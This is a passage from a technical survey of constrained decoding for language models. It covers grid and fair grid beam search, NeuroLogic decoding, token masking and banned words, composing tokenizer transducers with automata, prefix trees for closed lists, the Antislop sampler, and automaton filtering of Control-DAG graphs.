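Hu and colleagues solved both problems with a trie, a tree in which phrases that begin with the same words share a branch. The program tracks several positions in the tree at once, one for each way the latest words could belong to a required phrase. A counter at the end of each branch records how many times the phrase must still appear. On German-to-English translation, the new version raised BLEU from 47.8 to 49.2 when the required text was a four-word phrase from the reference, and from 43.0 to 43.2 when it was three random words. It processed about five times as many sentences per second in batches of 20, but was little or no faster when translating one sentence at a time.

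Even the slower original made large projects possible. In *PARABANK*, Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019) used it to build a collection of English paraphrases by decoding hundreds of millions of sentences with constraints.

### Exponential, linear and constant growth

Researchers usually compare these methods by how often they run the language model, since that takes most of the time. Let *N* be the number of steps, *k* the beam width and *C* the number of required words, each a single token. The last two columns give the largest number of hypotheses at each step when *k* is 5.

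| Method | Growth | 4 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton-state beam search | *N* × *k* × 2^*C* | 80 | 5,120 |
| Grid beam search | *N* × *k* × (*C* + 1) | 25 | 55 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | *N* × *k* | 5 | 5 |

The first method's computation grows exponentially with the number of required words, the second's grows linearly, and the third's stays constant as long as *k* is fixed. But with ten required words, a beam of 5 leaves at least six of the eleven banks empty. To maintain quality, a user has to widen the beam as the number of required words increases, which brings back some of the linear growth.

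Counting also saves nothing when there is only one required phrase, because the grid then needs as many rows as the automaton has states.

### Why counting puts common words first

A single row of the grid holds competing hypotheses that contain different required words, which makes the comparison unfair. Placing a rare word greatly lowers a text's probability, so a text that has placed a common word instead looks better, even though its probability will drop just as much when it places the rare word later. Papay and Klinger showed in September 2026 that grid beam search therefore tends to place common words first and leave rare ones to the end.

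They illustrate this with four required words, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from most to least common, and a beam width of 3. Sentences that begin with a rare word are slightly more probable overall, and the best order is *dcba*. The following numbers are invented to fit their example. The four words typically have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, but as the first word they have 0.18, 0.10, 0.055 and 0.024. Later in the text, a word is 1.2 times as probable as usual if it follows a rarer one. For simplicity, the text contains only the required words.

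| Words placed | Hypotheses that grid beam search keeps | Beginning of the best sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* (0.18), *b* (0.10), *c* (0.055) | *d* (0.024) |
| 2 | *ba* (0.024), *ab* (0.018), *ca* (0.0132) | *dc* (0.00144) |
| 3 | *cab* (0.00132), *bac* (0.0012), *abc* (0.0009) | *dcb* (0.000173) |
| 4 | *cabd* (0.0000264), *bacd* (0.000024), *abcd* (0.000018) | *dcba* (0.0000415) |

The search drops *d* at the first step, and all three of its final sentences end in *d*. The best sentence, which starts with *d*, would have scored far below the others until the last word, when they have to include *d* and fall below it. Automaton-state beam search would have found the best sentence, because *d* would have had its own beam.

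The remedy is to charge each hypothesis in advance for the words it still lacks. Papay and Klinger call the result fair grid beam search. Within a row, it ranks each hypothesis *h* by

$$\ln P(h) - C(h)$$

where $P(h)$ is the model's probability for the text so far. The cost $C(h)$ is the smallest possible sum of $-\ln p(w)$ over the tokens *w* that would complete the constraint, and $p(w)$ is the average probability of the token *w* in this kind of text. For single words, this amounts to multiplying the hypothesis's probability by the typical probabilities of all the missing words. In the example, the first row's scores become 0.000018 for *a*, 0.000020 for *b*, 0.000022 for *c* and 0.000024 for *d*. The search now drops *a* instead, and it goes on to find *dcba*.

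The average probabilities come from the model's predictions in earlier searches with the same prompt, so they aren't available for the first text. Computing $C$ takes time exponential in the number of constraints, because it uses the full automaton. But it doesn't run the language model, and for the four or five words in these experiments it was a negligible part of the work.

### How large the bias is

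Papay and Klinger ran two experiments. In the first, a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, wrote one-sentence stories that had to contain five random words. The 1,000 sets of words came from the 5,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English. The prompt did not mention the words, so only the search could make them appear. The second experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and CommonGen, a set of tasks in which the model is given a few related concepts, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and writes a sentence about an everyday scene that uses them. Any inflected form of a word counted.

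They measured the rank correlation between how common a word is and how late it appears among the required words. A negative correlation means common words tend to appear earlier. They also measured the average negative log-probability of the sentences, which is lower for more probable sentences.

| Method | Correlation, random words | Negative log-probability, random words | Correlation, CommonGen |
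|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton-state beam search | 0.02 | 58.40 | not tested |
| Grid beam search | −0.10 | 60.81 | −0.28 |
| Fair grid beam search | 0.03 | 60.48 | −0.06 |

With random words, only the correlation for grid beam search differs significantly from zero. It is weak, but automaton-state beam search has no similar correlation with the same model and words, so it must come from the counting.

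A log-probability difference of 0.33 means that sentences from the fair version were typically about 1.4 times as probable as those from ordinary grid beam search, while sentences from automaton-state beam search were about 11 times as probable. The correction therefore closed roughly a seventh of the log-probability gap between the two methods. Most of the rest is presumably due to the number of hypotheses, since automaton-state beam search uses 32 beams for five required words and grid beam search uses six.

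On CommonGen the bias was larger, and the fair version improved the average log-probability by more than 1, a factor of at least 2.7 in probability. A small negative correlation remained. It may simply reflect how English orders these words, but checking that would require a result for automaton-state beam search.

The experiments leave out the most common practical case, in which the prompt tells the model which words to use. When Papay and Klinger tried this, the required words became much more probable overall, the averages no longer fitted, and the fair version performed erratically.

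### And, or and not

Counting also makes it awkward to express anything other than a list of words that must all appear. NeuroLogic decoding, from Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not". The user writes the constraint as a set of clauses that must all hold, each consisting of alternatives joined by "or". A recipe might have to satisfy

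("steak" or "beef") and "garlic" and not "pork".

The program tracks each clause's status and whether that status can still change. The clause requiring "garlic" is permanently met once the word appears, and the clause forbidding "pork" permanently fails once "pork" appears.

At each step of the search, the program first discards every hypothesis in which a clause has failed for good. Of the rest, it keeps only those that rank high in both probability and number of clauses met. Next, it groups the remaining hypotheses by exactly which clauses are met for good. A text with "steak" and a text with "garlic" belong to different groups, although each has met one clause. Finally, it fills the beam by taking the best hypothesis from each group in turn, starting with the group whose best hypothesis scores highest. The score includes a bonus for being partway through a required phrase. If "apple tree"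 is required, "The boy climbs an apple" gets half the full bonus.

Grouping by exact set resembles automaton-state beam search, but all the groups share one beam of fixed size, so the computation stays at *N* × *k*. With *C* required words there can be 2^*C* groups, and if there are more groups than slots, some groups are left out. In the four-word example above, a NeuroLogic beam with three slots would keep *a*, *b* and *c* and also drop *d*. Exact grouping removes the bias only when the beam is wide enough for every group.

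NeuroLogic decoding also does not require the text to meet every constraint. It searches for texts that score well after a penalty for each unmet clause, then returns the best of those that meet the most clauses. In a test on cooking recipes with nine ingredients on average, the recipes mentioned 95.8% of the required ingredients, compared with 86.5% for ordinary beam search. The number of ingredients that did not belong fell from 14.3 to 0.6 per 100 required ones.

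### Looking ahead for missing words

*NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) also scores each candidate by how likely a missing phrase is to appear soon. The name refers to A\*, a search algorithm that ranks partial paths by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The model generates a few tokens beyond each candidate, and the program finds the highest probability that a missing phrase receives anywhere in that continuation. It then adds the logarithm of this probability, multiplied by a weight, to the candidate's score. Pruning and grouping stay the same.

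In one example, "snow" is required and has not appeared yet. The model gives "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word. But "snow" is much more likely to appear a few words after "winter" than after "summer", so the search ranks "winter" higher.

Fair grid beam search also estimates what is still to come, but it uses typical word frequencies and ignores the context. The lookahead takes the context into account but considers only the missing phrase that is easiest to reach, while the fair version's estimate covers all the missing phrases. A candidate can therefore get a good lookahead score even if its last required word will be very hard to place.

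Lu and colleagues compared five methods on CommonGen, using the language model GPT-2 after training it on the task. Human judges gave each sentence an overall rating on a three-point scale.

| Method | Required words present (%) | BLEU | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton-state beam search | 97.6 | 20.6 | 2.23 |
| Grid beam search | 97.4 | 18.4 | 2.01 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.5 | 18.7 | 2.15 |
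| NeuroLogic | 97.7 | 26.7 | 2.50 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | 97.8 | 28.2 | 2.59 |

For the words "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", while NeuroLogic with lookahead produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth". In Lu and colleagues' earlier test on the same task, ordinary beam search scored a BLEU of 24.7 and included 82.2% of the required words. Compared with ordinary beam search, the three older methods included more of the words but produced worse sentences, while the NeuroLogic methods included more of the words and produced better sentences.

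NeuroLogic's ability to choose between "run", "runs" and "running" is a likelier explanation for the difference than grouping by exact set. Grouping can't be the main reason, because automaton-state beam search also does it, with many more hypotheses. Lu and colleagues write that earlier methods typically handle only "and", not "or", which suggests that those methods had to place one fixed form of each word. If so, part of the difference comes from an easier constraint rather than a better search. A fairer comparison was possible, because Anderson and colleagues' automata can accept alternative forms.

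The lookahead itself helped more when the model had no training on the task, raising BLEU from 24.7 to 28.6 and the overall rating from 2.50 to 2.70. It worked best at five to seven tokens and got worse beyond that, probably because longer guesses about the text are less reliable. It also requires extra runs of the model, which the formula *N* × *k* leaves out. For the model without task training, Lu and colleagues tried only the kind of lookahead that needs the least computation, a single greedy continuation, because the others needed too much.

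## Banning words and limiting output to an allowed vocabulary

A program can ban words or limit output to an allowed vocabulary by removing the forbidden options at each step and letting the model choose among the rest, so it doesn't need the kind of search used to force words into a text. The difficulty is applying a list of words to a model that chooses tokens, which are often only parts of words.

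### Masking tokens

Deutsch, Upadhyay and Roth (2019), in *A General-Purpose Algorithm for Constrained Sequential Inference*, described the method in general form. An automaton reads the output in step with the model. Before each choice, the program adds a score from the automaton to the model's log-probability for every candidate:

$$\log \tilde{p}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + A(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

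The score $A$ is 0 for a symbol that the automaton permits in its current state and −∞ for any other. This is the mask introduced earlier, and it works with greedy decoding, sampling or beam search.

With several constraints, applying a separate mask for each automaton can leave the decoder with no valid next symbol. Suppose one constraint allows only "ab" and "cd", and another allows only "ad" and "cd". Both permit "a" as the first symbol, but the first then requires "b" and the second requires "d". The intersection of the two automata avoids this by permitting only "c" at the start. Because intersections can become very large, Deutsch and colleagues build them only as needed. Their program first decodes without constraints. If the output violates any constraints, the program adds one of them to the intersection and decodes again, repeating this until the output satisfies them all.

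Their experiments were on parsing and labelling sentences, where the model's output symbols were the same tags and brackets that the constraints referred to. A mask works just as directly on a large language model if every permitted answer is a single token. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. Irregular spacing in the prompt cut the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 1B, from 43% to zero on one set of questions. Penalising all tokens except the permitted answers, together with a prompt that listed the options, restored accuracy to over 40%.

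Yao and colleagues call any finite penalty soft, but they subtract it from probabilities rather than logits. Because probabilities never exceed 1, a penalty of 1 already puts every disallowed token at or below every permitted one. The researchers acknowledge that the method may work poorly when an answer spans several tokens, as most words and names do.

### Why a list of tokens is not a list of words

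Suppose we want to ban the word "catatonic", and the tokenizer splits it into "cat" and "atonic". Masking "cat" blocks the word, but *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also blocks every other word whose first token is "cat", which might include "catalogue" and "category". Masking "atonic" would block fewer other words, though it could still block "diatonic".

A better rule masks "atonic" only when the previous token is "cat". vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, has a function that applies this rule to banned words. The function converts the banned word to tokens and compares all but the last with the most recent tokens of the output. If they match exactly, it sets the logit of the banned word's last token to −∞. It masks a single-token banned word at every step.

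This spares "catalogue", but it leaves two gaps. First, the function matches only one way of splitting the word into tokens, so the model can still write "catatonic" as "cat", "aton" and "ic" if its vocabulary has those tokens. Second, many tokenizers attach a space to the token that follows it, so a word has different tokens at the start of a text than in the middle of a sentence. vLLM's function converts the word both with and without a leading space, but keeps the version with the space only if both versions have the same number of tokens. If "tapestry" is one token with a space and two without, the ban covers only the version without the space, and the model can still use the word in the middle of a sentence, where it is most likely to occur.

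Lists of allowed words have the opposite problem, because the allowed tokens can combine into words that aren't on the list. Krishnan, Alabi and Klakow (2023), in *On the N-gram Approximation of Pre-trained Language Models*, generated text to train a speech recogniser for particular subjects, such as conversations about films. They split every word of their training data into tokens and let GPT-2 use only those tokens. The output still contained words that weren't in the training data, mostly new combinations of familiar stems and endings. For the film conversations, 1,210 words in the test set were missing from the training data, but only 980 were missing from the generated text.

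Krishnan and colleagues welcomed the new words because they help a speech recogniser, but for the booking assistant they would be errors. If the assistant's list contains "Performance" (split into "Perform" and "ance") and "Rihanna" ("Ri" and "hanna"), a mask that allows these four tokens also permits "Performhanna".

### Turning a rule about characters into a rule about tokens

Koo and colleagues write the constraint over characters, which are the same for every model, and a program translates it into a constraint over tokens. The translation uses a transducer, an automaton that also produces output. Their detokenising transducer reads tokens and outputs the characters they stand for.

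The transducer has one central state, where it starts and ends, and a loop for each token. The loop for "foo" outputs "f", "o" and "o" in turn, and reads the token "foo" on the last step, as it returns to the central state. After any token, the transducer can follow any loop, so it accepts every sequence of tokens and outputs the corresponding text. Tokens that start with the same characters can share the first part of their loops.

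The program then *composes* this transducer with the character automaton, meaning it feeds the transducer's output into the automaton. The result is a single automaton that reads tokens.

Koo and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of five tokens: "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food". The constraint is the regular expression `(foo)+d`, which matches one or more copies of "foo" followed by "d", as in "food" and "foofood". Its character automaton needs five states. State 0 is the start, states 1, 2 and 3 track how much of the current "foo" has appeared, and state 4 is the accepting state, reached after the final "d". From state 3, an "f" leads back to state 1 and begins another "foo".

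To find where a token leads, follow its characters one by one. From state 0, "food" passes through 1, 2 and 3 and arrives at 4. "For" gets as far as state 2 and fails at "r". Doing this for every token gives the composed automaton, in which a dash means that the mask forbids the token:

| State | Text so far | "f" | "oo" | "foo" | "for" | "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1 | – | 3 | – | 4 |
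| 1 | ends in the "f" of a new "foo" | – | 3 | – | – | – |
| 3 | ends in a complete "foo" | 1 | – | 3 | – | 4 |
| 4 | complete | – | – | – | – | – |

State 2 is not in the table because no token ends after "fo". In state 4, only the end-of-text token is allowed. Each row of the table is a mask, so the program only has to keep track of the current state, look up its row, and move to the next state after choosing a token.

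The vocabulary has no token for a lone "d", so every output must end with the token "food". This token covers both the last "foo" and the "d", although they are separate parts of the regular expression. A hand-written program would need a special case for every such overlap.

The table also contains every way of splitting the same text. "Foofood" can be "foo" and "food", or "f", "oo" and "food". Each "foo" before the last one can be one token or two, so a text with *n* copies of "foo" has 2^(*n*−1) token sequences. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that with real vocabularies, too, the number of alternative token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. Koo and colleagues prove that their composed automaton accepts a token sequence exactly when its text matches the regular expression, so the automaton covers every valid split without listing them all.

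This repairs the ban on "catatonic". A character automaton for the ban tracks how many of the word's opening letters the text currently ends with, from 0 to 8, and has no permitted state for 9. After the token "cat", the count is 3. The composed automaton then allows "alogue" but forbids "atonic", which would bring the count to 9. It also allows "aton", which brings the count to 7, but then forbids "ic".

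Banning a string of letters can still rule out too much, since "education" contains "cat". To ban only the word, the automaton also has to check that no letter comes directly before or after it. The text then breaks the ban only when the word ends, so after "cat" the mask forbids spaces, punctuation and the end of the text but permits further letters. "Cats" remains possible unless it is also on the list.

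Composition enforces a vocabulary constraint the same way. If "Performance" and "Performing" are the only allowed words that begin with "Perform", the mask permits "ance" and "ing" after the token "Perform" but not "hanna".

Bans can make the composed automaton very large because they permit nearly every token in nearly every state, so each state may need over 100,000 edges. Koo and colleagues avoid this for common kinds of free text by storing a ready-made mask, such as "any token without a line break", and attaching it to a single edge.

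Researchers tested their constrained decoding system by asking two small Gemma models for answers in a fixed format. Without constraints, the 2-billion-parameter model used the right format in 9% of its answers and the 7-billion-parameter model in 65%. With constraints, both models used it in every answer.

### Whether to allow every way of splitting a text

A ban has to cover every token sequence that spells the forbidden word, or the word can slip through. When the constraint describes what the model *may* write, one token sequence for each text would be enough to make the text reachable. Koo and colleagues show with an invented example why this can still go wrong. A model may write either `foo(123)` or `bar(456)`, and each has two token sequences:

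| Text | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `foo(123)` | `fo`, `o(1`, `2`, `3)` | 0.4 |
| `bar(456)` | `bar`, `(`, `456`, `)` | 0.3 |
| `foo(123)` | `foo`, `(`, `123`, `)` | 0.2 |
| `bar(456)` | `ba`, `r(4`, `5`, `6)` | 0.1 |

The model gives `foo(123)` a higher probability than `bar(456)`, whether we compare the most likely token sequence for each text (0.4 against 0.3) or the sum of each text's two sequences (0.6 against 0.4). A simple system might require tokens to end where names, brackets and numbers end. This rule removes the first and last rows, which makes `bar(456)` the most likely output.

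A better candidate for the single permitted sequence is the text's canonical tokenisation, the one the tokenizer always produces for that text. The model saw its training data in this form. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) therefore proposes restricting models to canonical tokenisations. This would also make bans simpler, because the program would no longer have to block unusual ways of splitting a word into tokens. Koo and colleagues point out that other researchers have built an automaton that accepts only canonical sequences, which a program could compose with any constraint.

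The effect of allowing non-canonical token sequences seems to depend on the text. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) had a model choose names of software tools from lists of 500 to 5,000. The model produced the same tokens in all 400 trials whether or not non-canonical sequences were allowed. But *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes a case where greedy decoding under a mask wrote four spaces as four separate tokens and split "house" into "h", "ous" and "e", using about 40% more tokens in all. Both versions were valid text, and the margin between the token choices was so small that the same model could produce the canonical version on different software.

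### Looking up tokens in an index

Koo and colleagues were responding to *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), which had solved much of the same problem without a transducer. Willard and Louf's method, implemented in the software library Outlines, prepares an index that lists the permitted tokens for every state of the character automaton. To build the index, a program tries each token in the vocabulary from every state that can read its first character, then follows the remaining characters. If it reaches the end of the token without getting stuck, it adds the token to the starting state's list.

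Their example is a regular expression for decimal numbers, which allows some digits, then at most one decimal point, then more digits. The vocabulary is "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the index lists everything except "A". If the model chooses "1", the same four tokens remain possible. If it chooses ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain possible.

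For regular expressions, the index and the composed automaton contain much the same information. Willard and Louf make this observation about an earlier transducer method. They present the lack of a full transducer as an advantage, because a programmer can add the index to existing regular-expression software without changing that software. Composition turns every part of the problem into a standard operation on automata, with well-tested software and known proofs. The composed automaton is also much faster to prepare than the index.

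The two approaches can differ when a token leads to a dead end. According to *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), a token is valid if it leads to a "live" state of the character automaton, one from which the automaton can still accept. Suppose we add the token "fo" to the earlier vocabulary. It leads to state 2, which is live because one more "o" would complete "foo". But no token is a single "o", and "oo" is one letter too many, so the model could not continue. In an automaton over tokens, state 2 would have no outgoing edges, and a standard clean-up step would remove it and the edge for "fo".

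A larger difference appears with grammars, which can describe nested structures, such as program code, that regular expressions can't handle. Koo and colleagues reported in 2024 that Outlines' grammar mode did not let a token cross the boundary between two grammatical units. It would therefore have forbidden `r(4`, which could change the ranking as shown above. Their own method allows such tokens by composing the same detokenising transducer with a more powerful automaton that has a memory stack.

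### Choosing one name from a closed list

Sometimes the whole output has to be one item from a known list, such as a product category or the title of an encyclopedia article. The natural tool is a prefix tree, or trie, which the previous section used to track required phrases. Here, the mask allows only the tokens that branch from the current position in the tree.

De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, used a prefix tree to identify the people, places and things mentioned in a text. Their system, GENRE, reads a passage with a marked name and writes the title of the matching Wikipedia article. The tree holds about 6 million titles and has about 17 million internal nodes, which take up 600 megabytes. Titles average six tokens, so a beam search finds a good one in a few steps without scoring all 6 million. The method is ordinary beam search with a mask,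 though De Cao and colleagues also call it "constrained beam search".

Unlike most masks, theirs does not rescale the permitted tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. They tried both versions, and not rescaling worked better. If the tree permits only one continuation and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, rescaling would raise that to 1, so an implausible token would not lower the title's score. Without rescaling, the score falls by a factor of 100.

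GENRE's average F1 across six test sets was 88.8 when the tree held only a short list of candidates supplied for each name, 85.1 without those candidates, and 79.6 without any constraint. The tree therefore helped considerably, although the trained model found most of the right titles without it.

A prefix tree limits the output to names on a closed list, while a lexical constraint requires a particular name to appear somewhere in a sentence. A mask is enough for the closed list, because every permitted token brings the output closer to a complete name and the tree has a limited depth. If a sentence must include "Baan Thai House & Wine Bar", the program needs one of the searches described earlier. That search ensures that the right name appears but leaves the rest of the sentence free. With a closed list of restaurants, the output is always a real restaurant, but the model could choose the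 wrong one.

GENRE can also apply the prefix tree of titles to only part of an output. In one task, it copies a text and adds links, as in "In 1503, [Leonardo](Leonardo da Vinci) began painting the [Mona Lisa](Mona Lisa)". Outside a link, the model can only copy the next token or open a square bracket. Inside the square brackets, it can only copy the next token or close the bracket. Inside the parentheses, it must follow the tree. The program computes these masks during generation because there are far too many possible annotated texts to store.

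GENRE's tree consists of tokens and allows only one token sequence per title. Xu and Bouyarmane instead build a tree of characters, for lists of up to 100,000 items. They intend it for AI agents that choose among thousands of software tools and for medical coding, where the American list of diagnoses has 74,719 codes. Codes share many opening characters, so the 555,723 characters in that list fit in a tree of 104,709 nodes.

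In a character tree, tokens and nodes again don't match one to one, because a token can span several nodes. Xu and Bouyarmane deal with this using the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which finds all occurrences of many strings in a single pass over a text. Here the strings are the model's tokens, and each path through the tree is treated as a text. For each node, the program records every token that begins there and stays within the tree, and these tokens form the node's mask.

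For example, suppose the list is `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records`. With a small vocabulary, the mask at the start permits only "medical". The next mask permits "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec", and each of those leaves only one continuation. With a real vocabulary, the model could also begin with "med" and continue with "ical". If one item is the beginning of another, as with `get` and `get_user`, the mask after "get" allows the text either to end or to continue.

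Xu and Bouyarmane prove that their masks permit the same tokens as those from a general automaton. In the proof, they also call the tree the smallest automaton for the list, which is generally wrong. For example, "medical_bill" and "medical_cod" can only be completed with "ing", so a smaller automaton could merge their nodes and still produce the same masks.

Every output is then on the list, but it may not be the right item. These are the accuracies of an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, in sorting questions and requests into categories:

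| Test (number of labels) | Direct answer, free | Direct answer, masked | Reasoning first, free | Reasoning first, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (42) | 36.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 | 63.1 |
| MASSIVE (59) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Banking77 (77) | 48.8 | 56.8 | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| CLINC150 (150) | 72.4 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 73.8 |

The mask helped most when the model reasoned before answering, because without the mask, its answers were then often not valid labels. But when the model answered directly on CLINC150, the mask lowered accuracy by more than nine points.

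### Going back after a banned phrase appears

Even a mask that covers every token sequence for a banned word acts only at the last token. By then, the text already contains the start of the word, such as "cat" or "cataton" for "catatonic". The model has to finish the word some other way, whereas a human writer would go back and choose a different one.

Paech and colleagues' Antislop sampler does this for words and phrases that language models overuse. For example, the name "Elara" occurred about 85,000 times as often in stories by the model Gemma 3 12B as in human text. The researchers note that asking a model to avoid such words has limited effect and may backfire.

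The sampler lets the model write freely and stores the probabilities at each step. After each token, it checks the text for banned patterns, and it acts only once a whole pattern has appeared. It then returns to the pattern's first token and lowers that token's probability:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The ban strength *s* ranges from 0 to 1. Before drawing again, the sampler applies the min-p filter, which removes all tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. This prevents the model from replacing the banned phrase with nonsense. Only complete matches count, so "catalogue" is still allowed. Patterns can also be regular expressions, such as one that matches the construction "It's not X, it's Y".

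In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B wrote 1,000 texts under each condition, with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with token banning, which subtracts 100 from the logit of a pattern's first token. GPT-5 rated the writing from 0 to 100 and gave the unmodified model 67.8. Token banning made the writing unusable even with 2,000 patterns, and with 8,000 the score fell to 28. The texts became repetitive and incoherent and contained spelling errors. The sampler removed all the listed patterns at every list size and scored slightly above the unmodified model.

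The result is strong evidence against banning first tokens, which removes thousands of useful tokens along with the unwanted phrases. It doesn't show that backtracking is better than an automaton that blocks only complete matches, because Paech and colleagues did not test one. A language model gave the ratings, which covered only creative writing. Backtracking also slows generation considerably, so they trained a version of the model to avoid the patterns without it. That version kept its writing quality but removed only 83 to 92% of the banned patterns.

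At lower settings, the sampler no longer imposes a hard constraint. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, *s* is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, and the next best token, "Mural", has 0.0005. The sampler multiplies 0.99 by 10⁻², which leaves 0.0099. "Mural" has only about 5% of that, which is below the 10% threshold in this example, so min-p removes it. "Tapestry" is then the only candidate, so the model writes it again. To avoid an endless loop, the sampler accepts the word and ignores this match from then on.

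Under the same assumptions, "Mural" would become a candidate at a strength of about 0.23, and "Tapestry" would drop out only above about 0.43. Paech and colleagues designed the softer settings for this kind of request. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories but let the model use a banned phrase when it was requested in the prompt. They describe a strength of 1 as effectively a hard ban. The formula still leaves the banned token a ten-billionth of its original probability, but min-p removes it unless the model originally gave it a probability extremely close to 1.

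## Filtering a whole set of candidate sentences with automata

The searches described so far write from left to right and have to discard hypotheses before the sentences are complete. Control-DAG, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead starts with a model that produces a compact graph containing a huge number of candidate sentences. Automata then remove every sentence that breaks a constraint, and a search picks a probable one from those that remain. The method requires a model that predicts many positions at once.

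### Why parallel models drop names and invent words

A non-autoregressive model predicts the tokens at all positions at once, which is much faster than predicting them one by one. But the token chosen at one position can't depend on the tokens chosen at the others. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) illustrates this with German translations of "Thank you". Suppose "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" are equally likely. A model that treats the two positions separately learns that the first word is "Danke" or "Vielen" and the second is "schön" or "Dank", each with probability 0.5. It then produces "Danke Dank" as often as "Danke schön", and half of its translations are mixtures of the two phrases.

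Mixing can also repeat words. According to *Mask-Predict* (2019), this happens when the model is confident about the same word at several positions. With subword tokens, mixing also produces non-words. When a reply had to include "peachtree station", one method that Chen and colleagues tested produced "peachtreee station". Long names are especially prone to these errors because all their tokens have to appear in the right order.

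Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, reduced the mixing by giving the model more positions than the sentence needs and several routes through them. The positions are the vertices of a graph whose edges lead only forwards. Each vertex has one probability distribution over tokens and another over the vertices that can come next. "Danke schön" can then occupy one pair of vertices and "Vielen Dank" another. For an input *x*, the probability of writing the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_M$ along a path of vertices $a_1, \dots, a_M$ is

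$$p(y, a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid a_i, x) \prod_{i=1}^{M-1} p(a_{i+1} \mid a_i, x)$$

The model still computes all these probabilities in one pass. It translated 7 to 14 times as fast as left-to-right models, and its best version scored 0.6 BLEU higher on Chinese-to-English translation.

Some mixing remains because the tokens are still independent of each other once the path is fixed. Huang, Ke and Huang (2023), in *Directed Acyclic Transformer Pre-training for High-quality Non-autoregressive Text Generation*, trained a model of this type on 16 gigabytes of English text. When it wrote questions about a passage, its output shared more words with the reference questions than a comparable left-to-right model's output did. But human judges rated its grammar worse in 37% of comparisons and better in 15%.

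### From graph to weighted automaton

A weighted automaton is a finite-state automaton with a cost on every edge. The cost of a path is the sum of its edge costs, so the automaton ranks the sequences it accepts. Control-DAG turns each vertex of the model's graph into a state and moves the tokens onto the edges. If vertex *u* can write token *t* and lead to vertex *v*, the automaton gets an edge from *u* to *v* with the label *t* and the cost

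$$-\ln p(t \mid u) - \ln p(v \mid u)$$

Adding negative logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest path is the most probable one.

Every vertex assigns some probability to every token in the vocabulary, so an automaton that included them all would be enormous. For the dialogue experiments, the program kept only the three most probable tokens and the three most probable next vertices at each vertex, which gives at most nine edges per vertex. This loses little, because in the trained model a vertex had on average about 1.6 tokens and 1.7 next vertices with a probability above 0.2.

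Pruning can break a required name, however. If "Thai" is only the fourth most probable token at the vertices after "Baan", pruning removes it, and no path contains the restaurant's full name. To repair this, wherever a vertex has kept a token from a required phrase, the program adds the phrase's next token back to the vertices that follow, with a weight based on the model's own probability for that token. Because the program goes through the graph in order, it can restore the rest of a name one token at a time, but only if the first token survives the pruning.

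### An intersection by hand

The following graph is a very small, invented example. The reply may use only the words "reservation", "booking", "at" and "Baan", and it must contain "Baan", which stands in for the restaurant's full name.

| Vertex | Tokens | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "book" (0.6), "reserv" (0.4) | 2 (1.0) |
| 2 | "ation" (0.7), "ing" (0.3) | 5 (0.8), 3 (0.2) |
| 3 | "at" (1.0) | 4 (1.0) |
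| 4 | "Baan" (1.0) | 5 (1.0) |
| 5 | end of text | none |

The graph contains eight texts. The most probable is "bookation" (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336), which is not a word and leaves out the restaurant.

The automaton for the required name has two states, "name missing" and "name present". The vocabulary automaton has three: "between words", "after *reserv*", where it accepts only "ation", and "after *book*", where it accepts only "ing". A state of the intersection combines a vertex with one state from each automaton. After the program has removed all dead ends, six edges remain:

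| From | Token | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, name missing, between words | "reserv" | 2, name missing, after "reserv" | 0.4 |
| 1, name missing, between words | "book" | 2, name missing, after "book" | 0.6 |
| 2, name missing, after "reserv" | "ation" | 3, name missing, between words | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 2, name missing, after "book" | "ing" | 3, name missing, between words | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
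| 3, name missing, between words | "at" | 4, name missing, between words | 1.0 |
| 4, name missing, between words | "Baan" | 5, name present, between words | 1.0 |

Vertex 2 has become two states, which record how the current word began. The shortcut from vertex 2 to vertex 5 is gone because it would end the text without the name. Two texts are left: "reservation at Baan", with a probability of 0.056 and a negative log probability of 2.88, and "booking at Baan", with 0.036 and 3.32. The program outputs the first.

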